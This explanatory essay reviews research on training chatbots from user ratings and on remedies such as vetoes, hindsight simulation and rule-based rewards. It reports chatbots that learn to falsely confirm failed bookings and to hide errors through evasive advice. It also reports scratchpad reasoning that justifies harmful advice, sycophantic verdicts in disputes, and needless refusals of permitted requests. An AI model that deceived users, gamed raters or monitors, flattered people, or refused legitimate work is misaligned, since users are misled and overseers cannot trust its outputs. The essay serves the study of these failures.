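Developers could also keep the ratings and try to counteract their effect. The researchers first mixed ordinary safety data into every round, using two public collections of human preferences between safer and less safe replies. They hoped this would stop the chatbot from ever trying the most harmful replies. The added data made little difference, even when it was 75% of the training examples.

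This may be because the two kinds of data hardly conflicted. A model can learn both to refuse a stranger's request for dangerous instructions and to encourage a trusting user who wants to gamble. The safety data taught the chatbot to do well in situations like the ones it covered. General examples of honesty would probably protect a claims assistant less well than examples of correctly denied claims.

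Meta had some success adding a separate safety reward to its reward for hearts from users, but the safety reward scored the same replies that users were rating. Mixing in safety data, by contrast, trains the model on something else and doesn't change the reward for pleasing the user.

### A second model with a veto

The researchers then gave a veto to an independent rater, another AI model called GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversations that customers had rated most highly and removed any in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried three versions of this veto: a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer set of written principles, and a harm score from one to five with a low threshold for removal. In a fourth version, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The veto often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

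In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage customers from booking instead. One customer wanted a pass for a film festival but wondered whether reading subtitles for several films would be tiring. Before any training on ratings, the chatbot told the customer there was a technical problem and it would try again. After training without a veto, it invented the details of a $50 pass. After training with a veto, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before committing to a whole weekend.

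None of that advice is false, and a friend might say the same, but it is misleading because the chatbot left out the failed request, which the customer would have wanted to know about. The veto therefore replaced a lie that customers would have discovered when they turned up without a real pass with an evasion they might never notice. The customer had also supplied the argument against booking. Other customers in the experiment voiced similar doubts, which made evasion easier for the chatbot than it would be with a more determined customer.

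The veto failed even though GPT-4o-mini could see the tool's error message, so hidden information can't explain the failure. The researchers had also told it that hiding an error from the customer counts as deception, but it still let through many conversations in which the chatbot steered the customer away.

In the therapy and political settings, the veto did remove most of the harmful conversations, and what remained was at worst borderline, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully. The researchers suspect that it extrapolated. If a slightly indulgent reply consistently scores above a slightly firmer one, training makes the chatbot more indulgent, possibly more so than any example in the data.

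Suppose the benefit agency removed every wrongful approval from its training data but kept applicants' ratings of the other replies. This would remove the worst examples but wouldn't change what applicants reward. The remaining replies to ineligible applicants would be denials and evasions, and if vague replies scored higher than clear ones, the assistant would learn to be vague. If the highest-rated denials were those that sounded most like approvals, it might even learn to approve ineligible applicants.

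Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, in which each behaviour that developers remove comes back in a subtler form. Checking one specific fact might work better than searching for harm in general. An independent rater could check whether each reply told the customer that the booking had failed. Lying, discouraging and carrying on would all fail that check. For a claims assistant, the rater could check whether the reply states the correct ruling, and the agency could count every other reply as a failure, however pleasant. Williams and colleagues did not test a check this narrow. Such a check is possible for bookings because the right answer is known in advance. The same is true of a savings limit, but not of most questions that people bring to a therapy chatbot.

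### Standard tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues also ran their trained chatbots on three public tests, in which lower scores are better. The first measures how much a user's stated belief changes the accuracy of answers to quiz questions. The second measures how much feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user says they like it or wrote it. The third measures how often a model completes a sentence with toxic language.

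| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users reward harm | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users reward harm | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
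| Risky advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The booking chatbot had learned to deceive its customers, but its test scores were the same as before because the tests contain no failed bookings for it to lie about. The therapy chatbot trained partly on safety data scored much better than the original model, although it still encouraged users' harmful behaviour. A developer who relied on these tests would have picked that chatbot as the safest of the seven.

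Such tests might be more sensitive if each question came with notes describing a user who wants harmful encouragement. In the discussion under the researchers' summary, one of the researchers guessed that the chatbots would then look much worse. A reader had proposed running tests of this kind separately for each user, with whatever the chatbot remembers about that person. The reply was that this would probably be affordable and catch some of the harmful behaviour, but not all of it.

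Reading a chatbot's reasoning also revealed less than one might hope. The researchers asked some of the trained chatbots to think in a private scratchpad before answering. A few wrote open plans to exploit the user, but far more often they wrote reasons why the harmful answer was good for the user. One chatbot had read that thousands of doctors were certain a particular user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. It concluded that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. A benefit official who read an assistant's reasoning for a wrongful approval might likewise find a sincere-looking argument about hardship, and would still need to check the applicant's savings.

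In the booking setting, the scratchpad stopped the chatbot from making up details of successful bookings, but the chatbot still didn't mention the error.

### How far the results carry over

No real customers took part in these experiments. The researchers say that repeatedly releasing such chatbots to the public would have been costly and possibly unethical. They aimed to show that ratings can produce this behaviour in plausible settings, and they don't estimate how often it would happen in a real service.

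The simulated customers are the weakest part of the evidence. A small language model played them, and the researchers' prompts shaped how it rated answers. A real customer might well prefer to hear at once that the booking had failed, so that she could phone the restaurant herself. If enough real customers felt that way, their ratings would train a chatbot to be honest about errors. Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter as long as some users reward bad answers, since the 2% test shows that a few can be enough. This argument holds for behaviour aimed at those few users, but it doesn't show that a minority could train a chatbot to lie to everyone.

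It is also unrealistic for a booking tool to fail every time. In a normal service most bookings succeed, so the model would learn nothing about failures from most ratings. A benefit office is closer to the experiment, because it can easily deny more applications than it approves.

The models were small even by 2024 standards. The researchers repeated the training with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and these also learned to exploit the ratings. Williams and colleagues also cite some evidence from real people. In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, ordinary RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Those evaluators had no stake in the answers, so the study supports the part of the booking result that depends on hidden information, but not the part that depends on customers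 wanting a table.

### Later studies with other models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted all of the four settings but the booking assistant. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, and the researchers measured how much worse each model treated those users than the others.

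Larger models tended to be less harmful in the therapy setting, where the rank correlation between model size and harm was −0.84, and more harmful in the advice and political settings, where it was +0.81 and +0.72. The therapy prompts cast the model as a therapist and explicitly stated that certain users were vulnerable, and larger models seem to have responded to both by being careful. In the other two settings, the model had to infer from a user's writing style what the user would reward. Larger models were better at this and acted on what they inferred. When Eshuijs and colleagues rewrote the advice setting step by step to resemble the therapy one, the correlation between size and harm disappeared and then began to reverse.

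The protection in the therapy setting came from safety training, not size alone. Two models with 7 billion parameters that had not had such training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Three models in one family treated the two groups the same before training on ratings, but one of them ended up worse than smaller models in that family. An agency therefore couldn't rely on a clean test result before this training to predict how the assistant would behave afterwards.

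Eshuijs and colleagues also examined which features of a reply raised the simulated rating. Plain refusals and words of caution lowered it in all three settings. Asking the user a question raised it in the therapy and advice settings. This is more evidence that a reply can earn a higher rating by putting off an answer, though asking a question can also be good practice when someone is discussing their troubles. More encouragingly, some of the larger models earned high ratings in the therapy setting with replies that did little harm. Harmful replies could earn high ratings too, but a reply didn't have to be harmful to do so, because tone and attention to the person's situation also counted.

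The models were released in 2023 and 2024, earlier than the study's date would suggest. Also, when a second AI model rated the same replies in the user's place, its ratings agreed poorly with the first model's, so results that depend on these ratings may change when a different model simulates the user.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) used a similar training loop with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model became substantially less honest once nearly 40% of the simulated users gave biased feedback. That figure is for dishonesty on general tests, so it is compatible with the much lower figure of 2% from the therapy experiment, where the narrowly targeted behaviour did not affect results on such tests.

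*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes other remedies that researchers have tried more recently, including rewards that penalize deception and signals from a model's monitoring of itself. A penalty on deception would address the false confirmation, but whether it would also cover a remark about tiring subtitles depends on how the developer defines deception. Nobody appears to have repeated the booking experiment with one of today's leading models or with real customers, so it remains the closest test of what happens when an AI must give bad news to the person who rates it.

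### Rating advice after seeing what came of it

A customer who is falsely told that her restaurant booking is confirmed gives a high rating if she rates the conversation immediately, but she would be unlikely to do so after arriving and finding she has no booking. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this difference, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model simulates what the customer would do next and how it would turn out, and the rater sees this outcome before rating the conversation.

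When a customer rates advice on the spot, she has to predict how well it will serve her, and the chatbot can earn a better rating by making her too optimistic. In RLHS, the outcome comes from a simulator that isn't given what the chatbot said. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, but not whether the product works, so it gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulator is inaccurate.

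The main test was a shop. Each customer was looking for one of ten types of product, such as a television or laptop, and had a requirement that the chatbot didn't know in advance. The chatbot could see a table with the prices and eight features of three options. The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask. She then bought one of the three or nothing. Liang and colleagues scored the result as follows:

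- 0 if she bought nothing
- −1 if she bought something that didn't meet her requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid

If two televisions met her requirement, at £800 and £1,000, buying the more expensive one would score 0.8. If none did, the best possible score would be 0, and the chatbot could help her get it only by telling her that the shop had nothing suitable, which is the same kind of bad news as a failed booking.

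The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons in which a simulated customer chose the better of two services. They used 10,000 of these for training and a separate set of 1,200 examples for testing.

Training on immediate ratings steadily raised customers' satisfaction while the true score fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. In general, hindsight training raised both satisfaction and the true score, which rose above zero. Satisfaction matched the true score best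 when the rater saw the whole outcome instead of only part of it.

Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. Chatbots trained only on shopping did better than before training on public tests of truthfulness and related qualities if they were trained with hindsight, and worse if they were trained on immediate ratings. In an online study, real people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot made better choices and were more satisfied.

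This is better evidence for a remedy than any of the vetoes produced, because hindsight removes the reward for a false claim instead of searching for false claims afterwards. Most of the evidence still comes from simulated customers and small models. The shop is also an especially favourable case, since the chatbot is supposed to achieve a good outcome for the customer.

### When hindsight does not help

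In the booking experiment, ratings given in hindsight should remove the chatbot's incentive to lie, but they might not stop it from discouraging people. The customer who skips the film festival spends the weekend at home and may think the advice was sensible. She would give the chatbot a lower rating only if the simulated outcome revealed that the chatbot's request had failed. Liang and colleagues did not test a setting with hidden errors.

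A claims assistant has a harder problem, because an applicant it correctly denied may be just as unhappy a year later. She still has no benefit, and she has learned nothing that she didn't know at the time. An applicant it wrongly approved has had a year of payments. Hindsight corrects a rater's mistaken expectations, but the outcome can still affect the rating even if all those expectations were accurate.

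A wrongly approved applicant might lower her rating if the agency asked for its money back. In the earlier illustration, an approval earns a reward of 0.86 and a denial 0.61. If an approval followed by a demand for repayment earned 0.30, the agency would have to reclaim the money in about 45% of wrongful approvals before their average reward fell to that of a denial. If it usually reclaimed the money less often, a realistic simulation would still favour approving ineligible people. The developer could have the simulator show a demand for repayment after every wrongful approval, but that would require knowing which approvals were wrong, and a developer who knew that wouldn't need the simulation.

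Later course results were also a hindsight measure of teachers, but they came from exams, while RLHS uses the opinion of someone in the original customer's position. For a benefit claim, the equivalent of those exams would be an independent review of the ruling.

Hindsight could still improve how an assistant delivers a denial. An applicant who gets an evasive reply may be content that day, but two months later she may have missed the chance to apply for something else. A clear denial would have let her start looking at once. Neither reply would get her any money from the claim, so a difference in later ratings would mostly reflect how useful the reply was. An agency could compare these ratings among correctly denied applicants only, and use them to reward clear denials over evasive ones.

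## Users who are refused or told they are in the wrong

A small language model played the customers in the booking experiment, but researchers have also recorded how real people react when a chatbot refuses their requests. Much of this evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where people enter a prompt and choose between two models' answers or declare a tie. Because the prompt is their own, they usually have a personal stake when they rate a refusal.

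### How refusals fare in users' votes

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 votes on single prompts. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest with about 88% accuracy. The classifier separated refusals on ethical grounds, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from refusals for lack of ability, such as being unable to look up today's gold price. It also identified disclaimers, which are answers that include a concern but still attempt to help.

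| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals lost about six times for every win. If we leave out ties, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the competing answers a lead of about 1.8, somewhat more than the 1.5 for favourable peer reviews. Disclaimers did much better, so users seem to mind a warning far less than a refusal.

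The votes don't show whether the refusals were right. Pasch ran the prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 30% of those that had drawn an ethical refusal. Many of the others were requests for things like edgy jokes or ways to cheat in a video game, and users had good reason to be annoyed. Users are a little more forgiving when a refusal has an obvious justification, but they still usually prefer the other answer. Refusals of flagged prompts won only 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the rest. Even on prompts about illegal activity, refusals won 15% of votes and lost 34%.

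Votes on a comparison site may differ from what people do in ordinary use. Chatbots' answers vary randomly, so a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers one that is nearly identical. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. His data were logs of public conversations with 15 models, limited to prompts with some sign of risky content.

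Thirteen of Kireyev's 19 comparisons were precise enough to be useful. In seven, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one of them people seemed to write more after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users trying the same request again. His method separates the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request better than comparing different requests would. However, people who stop writing aren't necessarily dissatisfied.

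Users may prefer a false answer to none. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 exchanges with a chatbot. Its replies included correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals, although they recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.

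These participants' accuracy ratings contained information that their satisfaction ratings didn't, so a developer might do better to ask about accuracy. But these participants had nothing to gain from a particular answer. An applicant who has lost a benefit might give lower ratings for accuracy as well as satisfaction, just as authors at NeurIPS gave unfavourable reviews lower ratings when answering specific questions about them.

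### What a gentler refusal costs

Pasch found that longer ethical refusals did better, as did those that engaged with the user's request. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the style of refusals directly in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asking 480 people to rate eight replies each. The questions sounded neutral, and the researchers told participants what purpose to imagine. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people.

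Each reply was either a full answer or one of four styles of refusal. The table shows how much lower each style of refusal scored than a full answer, on seven-point scales. Full answers averaged about 5.5 for satisfaction.

| Style of reply | Satisfaction | How far the chatbot seemed to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses without elaborating | −3.45 | −4.18 |
| Refuses and offers related information | −2.74 | −3.13 |
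| Refuses and gives a reason | −2.68 | −3.39 |
| Gives general information without usable detail | −1.41 | −1.34 |

The last style, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a blunt refusal did. The purpose participants had in mind made almost no difference to their satisfaction overall. Whatever the purpose, they judged blunt refusals less ethically appropriate than full answers.

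Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, which they define as a reply that is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and never openly refuses. This can be sensible when a request involves dangerous details, but in a benefit office it would be an evasion. The second column suggests that many participants didn't notice they had been refused, though for a question like "How do vaccines work?" they may have wanted only general information.

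Openly declining and then offering related information, the closest honest alternative to partial compliance, scored 1.33 points lower for satisfaction. Some of that gap may come from admitting the refusal, but the replies also differed in how much they told the user. Training on ratings like these would therefore reward a claims assistant for hiding its denials.

The researchers then scored the same styles with five public reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. These often ranked partial compliance lowest. Several ranked blunt refusals first when the user's purpose was harmful, while two reward models preferred full answers to harmful requests regardless of purpose. Reward models therefore don't simply reproduce the preferences of people who have just been refused. Zheng and colleagues think the reward models' low scores for partial compliance partly explain why the nine chatbots they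 examined seldom used it.

### Replacing the user's rating with written rules

A developer can keep refusals in a model by having an AI grade them against written rules. The best-known early method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. An AI model compares answers using a list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful one, and the developer trains a reward model on its choices. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) argues that broad principles like these leave too much to the AI's discretion. The paper's method, developed at OpenAI, uses much more specific rules.

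First, people decide which requests the model should refuse and how. In the researchers' example policy, a request for criminal advice gets a brief apology and a plain refusal, while someone asking for a method of self-harm gets a refusal that acknowledges their distress. The model should comply with a request to classify a hateful message, because classifying it doesn't create more hateful content.

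The researchers then break the policy into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticizes the user" or "provides at least part of what the user asked for". They found that language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. For each answer, an AI grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The method adds these estimates to the ordinary reward:

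total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a number derived from the grader's estimates, and each w is a positive or negative weight. To set the weights, the researchers have a model write four answers to each prompt. For a request that should be refused, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals, and an answer containing the forbidden material. The researchers then fit the weights, aiming to make each better answer's total at least one point higher than each worse answer's.

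Suppose an agency used this method with applicants' ratings in place of the helpfulness reward. In the earlier illustration, the ratings were 0.86 for a wrongful approval and 0.61 for a correct denial. To put the denial a full point ahead, the rules would have to favour it by 1.25. Applicants' disappointment would still affect the reward, but no longer enough to change the ruling. The ratings could still influence the choice between two correct denials, where they are more useful.

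Mu and colleagues trained and compared three models: one on helpfulness ratings alone, one on those ratings plus safety ratings from experienced human annotators, and one on helpfulness ratings plus the rules. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
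| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with the rules was slightly less safe than the one trained on human ratings, but it refused needlessly far less often. The rules also required less human labelling, since the researchers tuned the grader on only 518 hand-labelled answers. The three models did about equally well on general tests of ability.

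In an earlier attempt, a model trained with the human ratings refused every acceptable request in the test. Only a third of the acceptable prompts in its training data had included a refusal as an example of a bad answer, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing could be a mistake. Adding such examples fixed most of the problem. The annotators had no stake in the answers, but their ratings still made the model refuse too often, whereas we would expect ratings from refused users to make it refuse too rarely. The experiment therefore shows that rules can improve on hired raters, but it doesn't test how well rules withstand ratings from people the model has refused.

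### Refusals in current models

OpenAI has since moved away from a simple choice between refusing and complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the training used for GPT-5, which penalizes unsafe content according to its severity and rewards answers that help the user, directly or indirectly. The model more often responds to a risky request with a safer alternative or with general information that leaves out the dangerous steps. This resembles the style that Zheng and colleagues' participants liked best, but it needn't be evasive if the model also tells the user what it has left out.

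Researchers continue to turn written principles into rewards. *From Constitutions to Control* describes splitting Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored items, with an AI helping to set their initial weights. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports that a newer method outperformed Constitutional AI on principles the model hadn't seen in training. With the newer method, refusals also included explanations and alternatives more often than with two simpler methods.

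Some refusals come from separate software rather than the trained model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 7,664 prompts. A filter stopped 794, and the model itself refused another 790. Training the model on users' ratings wouldn't weaken such a filter, because the filter is a different system. A benefit agency could similarly use ordinary software to block approval for any applicant with recorded savings above £10,000, whatever the assistant had learned.

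### Refusing too much

A filter or rule that ignores users' complaints can also turn away people with reasonable requests. The filter stopped 794 prompts, 517 of which came from collections that other researchers had labelled harmless. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well language models simulate computer environments and other settings, reports the same problem. Four Claude models refused 3,696 of its items between them, nearly all because of restrictions on cybersecurity content. The newer versions refused less often. Claude Fable 5 refused 1,309 items, and Fable 5.1 refused 668.

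Needless refusals can restrict legitimate speech too. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes models refusing to write material that criticizes governments. In one case, Claude Opus 4's reasons included a risk to individuals and the possibility of raising tensions. The board also found that refusals varied so much in form that they could confuse users.

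The reason a model gives for refusing can upset users further. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 70% of the refusals it examined gave ethical reasons, while only 6% cited a policy. Users may hear an ethical reason as an accusation, which could help explain why they rate ethical refusals so poorly in their votes. A claims assistant can usually avoid this by citing the savings limit, which has nothing to do with the applicant's character.

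### AI graders that like refusals

An AI grader loses nothing when a benefit claim is refused, but it can have its own biases. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had two language models judge the same pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users had voted on. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama 3 70B, compared with 8% among users.

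The AI judges declared fewer ties, which raised the win rates of every type of answer, so the ratio of wins to losses is a fairer comparison.

| Wins per 100 losses | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 109 | 105 | 109 |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 35 | 45 | 37 |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 16 | 62 | 46 |

The AI judges rated ethical refusals much more favorably than users did, but rated refusals for lack of ability only slightly more favorably, if at all. Pasch calls this moderation bias. He suspects that companies trained the judges to favor cautious answers, although he didn't test that explanation. He also warns of a feedback loop in which AI judges reward refusals in new models, whose preferences then shape later models.

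We can't tell from the difference who was right. Users may undervalue a refusal that protects somebody else, and the AI judges may reward unnecessary refusals. Most of the ethical refusals in this data were responses to prompts that the moderation tool hadn't flagged, so it would be a mistake to assume the judges were right just because they had no stake.

Asking a narrower question might reduce the bias. Pasch asked his judges which answer was better, which left them free to favour caution. In the rule-based method, the grader instead judges whether an answer refuses, and a separate policy determines whether it should have. But Mu and colleagues warn that using an AI grader can magnify the AI's biases, and they recommend checking its accuracy and using human data alongside it. Their smallest grader judged the statements with 44% accuracy and their largest with 94%, and models trained with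 larger graders refused fewer acceptable requests.

### Telling users that they are in the wrong

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that explicit rules are harder to write for more subjective tasks. Quarrels between friends, partners or relatives are an example, because there is no policy for deciding who should apologize. Many people now describe such quarrels to a chatbot and ask whether they were right.

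*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025; later published in *Science*) compared the answers of 11 AI models with people's judgments. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. When readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

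The readers had no stake in these quarrels, but they had heard only one side, and a popular vote doesn't prove who was at fault. Still, people tend to describe conflicts in their own favour, so if readers sided against a writer after reading only the writer's account, the other person's version would probably not have helped the writer.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's response. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Some got sycophantic responses that took their side, and others got responses that didn't. The sycophantic responses left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. People still rated these responses higher in quality, trusted the AI more, and were more inclined to use it again.

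In the experiments, people gave better ratings to advice that made them less willing to make amends. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had also done well in a test with users, but the test didn't measure how the flattery affected their relationships. The advice experiments measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they later did. They also don't show how users would rate being told, as kindly as possible, that they were wrong.

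Much of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never sees the conversation and can't rate it. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic responses were less likely to mention that person or their perspective. This might be one reason users became less willing to make amends.

Some of this behaviour may come from example answers rather than ratings, as Yang and colleagues found with open models. When the forum had judged a post's writer to be at fault, the small model SmolLM3 emotionally validated the writer in 62% of cases after learning to imitate example answers, and in 52% after preference training.

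### The same dispute from the other side

If nobody knows the right verdict in a dispute, it is hard to tell whether a model favours the user. *ELEPHANT* (2025) addresses this by giving a model both sides of the same dispute in separate conversations. In each conversation, a different party is the user and asks whether they were at fault.

Suppose a tenant and a landlord disagree about an £800 deposit. The tenant asks a chatbot who should have the money, and it says she should. In a new conversation, the landlord gives the same facts and asks the same question, and the chatbot says he should. We can tell that at least one of those rulings is wrong without knowing anything about the lease. The facts were the same both times, so the rulings most likely differ because a different person asked.

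The models in the ELEPHANT tests told both parties to a dispute that they weren't at fault in 48% of cases. A model that always sided with the user would do this in every case, one that decided each answer by coin toss would do it in 25% of cases, and one that ruled only on the facts would never do it.

The swap works only if both accounts contain the same facts. If the landlord's version leaves out the tenant's damage to the carpet, a different ruling may be reasonable. In some personal quarrels nobody is at fault, and a model could honestly reassure both people. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by using 1,591 disputes in which the forum had cleared the original writer, and by letting the model answer only that the user was or wasn't at fault. But forcing the model to choose between two verdicts may hide a more careful answer.

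A model can pass the test and still rule badly. If it always found for landlords, its rulings would be perfectly consistent. An agency would therefore also need to test it on some disputes with known answers.

The swap does have an advantage over tests of a reply's tone. ELEPHANT also scores how far a model validates users' feelings, softens criticism and accepts their description of events. *FIGS* (2026) objects that these scores count appropriate warmth as sycophancy, so a cold reply can look better than a kind one. Swapping the parties tests the verdict, so a chatbot can pass while being sympathetic to both people.

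Tone also seems easier to change than the verdict. ELEPHANT tested new instructions and further training as ways to reduce sycophancy, and they worked better on emotional validation and indirect language than on moral endorsement. A developer who changed only the tone could end up with a colder chatbot that still takes the user's side.

Tests of factual agreement are no substitute either. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that SycEval, a factual test, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of several models, while ELEPHANT ranked it the least.

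An agency could vary who asks about a benefit claim, even though the claim isn't a dispute between two people. It could submit the same case, with £14,000 in savings, once as an applicant hoping to qualify and once as an official checking the decision. If the assistant approved the claim for the applicant and rejected it for the official, its decision would depend on who was asking rather than on the savings limit.

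For real disputes, a developer could also ask both parties to rate the same ruling. The winner's high rating and the loser's low one would partly cancel out, which can't happen when only one of them talks to the chatbot. But the chatbot could raise both ratings by telling the tenant and the landlord that each has a good point and not deciding who should get the £800.

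## Community Notes: correcting people who also vote on the correction

Since 2021, X (formerly Twitter) has run Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers, including people on both sides of the argument, rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note under the post only if the ratings meet a standard. Some raters share the politics of the post's author, so they have a stake in the outcome, though it is usually loyalty to a side rather than money.

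During the pilot, when the programme was called Birdwatch, a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. A partisan note could pass that test if most of its raters came from one side. X replaced the vote count with a method that estimates each rater's side and discounts its effect on their ratings.

### Estimating a rater's side

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula at the core of the method. It predicts the rating that rater u will give to note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

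predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a general mean, which reflects how favourable ratings are overall.
- i_u is the rater's leniency. Someone who calls almost everything helpful has a high value.
- i_n is the note's own term, meaning whatever helpfulness the rest of the formula doesn't explain.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

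A computer estimates each rater's viewpoint without any data on their politics. It searches for the values that best reproduce all the recorded ratings, so people who repeatedly disagree about the same notes end up with opposite viewpoints. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, negative values match left-leaning raters and positive values match right-leaning ones.

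The search minimizes the squared errors of the predictions plus a penalty on the size of each term:

Σ (actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The penalty on a note's own term is five times the penalty on its viewpoint, so the fit attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can. Suppose ten raters with a viewpoint of +1, and nobody else, call a note helpful. If the general mean and the raters' leniency account for 0.2 of each rating, the note's own term and its viewpoint must account for the other 0.8. The total penalty is smallest when the note's own term is 0.13 and its viewpoint is 0.67. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if its own term was at least 0.40 and rated it not helpful at −0.08 or below. A note in between needed more ratings, so ten votes from one side were not enough to get this note shown.

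Suppose a post claims that a left-wing mayor has closed half of the city's 20 libraries, when she has closed two. One note gives the correct number and calls the mayor's critics liars. Another gives the correct number and links to the council's list. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. The general mean and leniency again add up to 0.2.

| | Insulting note | Plain note |
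|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 8 helpful | 2 helpful, 3 somewhat helpful |
| Right-leaning raters | 2 not helpful | 2 helpful, 3 somewhat helpful |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.50 | 0 |
| Note's own term | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Result | X doesn't show it | X shows it |

The insulting note has the higher average only because more left-leaning people rated it. The formula matches that note's ratings exactly, giving 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for left-leaning raters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for right-leaning raters. The table leaves out the penalties, which would slightly lower both notes' own terms without changing either result.

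A benefits agency can also discount applicants' stake in its decisions by scoring satisfaction separately for those it approved and those it refused, because it already knows who won. Community Notes has to infer each rater's side from past ratings, so the 2022 version ignored people with fewer than ten ratings. It also ran the calculation twice, and after the first run it dropped raters whose early votes matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written poorly rated notes. These filters removed about half of the raters. They keep out careless and hostile voters, but could also remove someone who was often right when most others were wrong.

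### What the notes achieve once X shows them

The notes seem to be accurate, at least about COVID-19 vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the programme, cites a study that found 97% of notes on the subject were entirely accurate. There are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, so the figure may be lower for other subjects.

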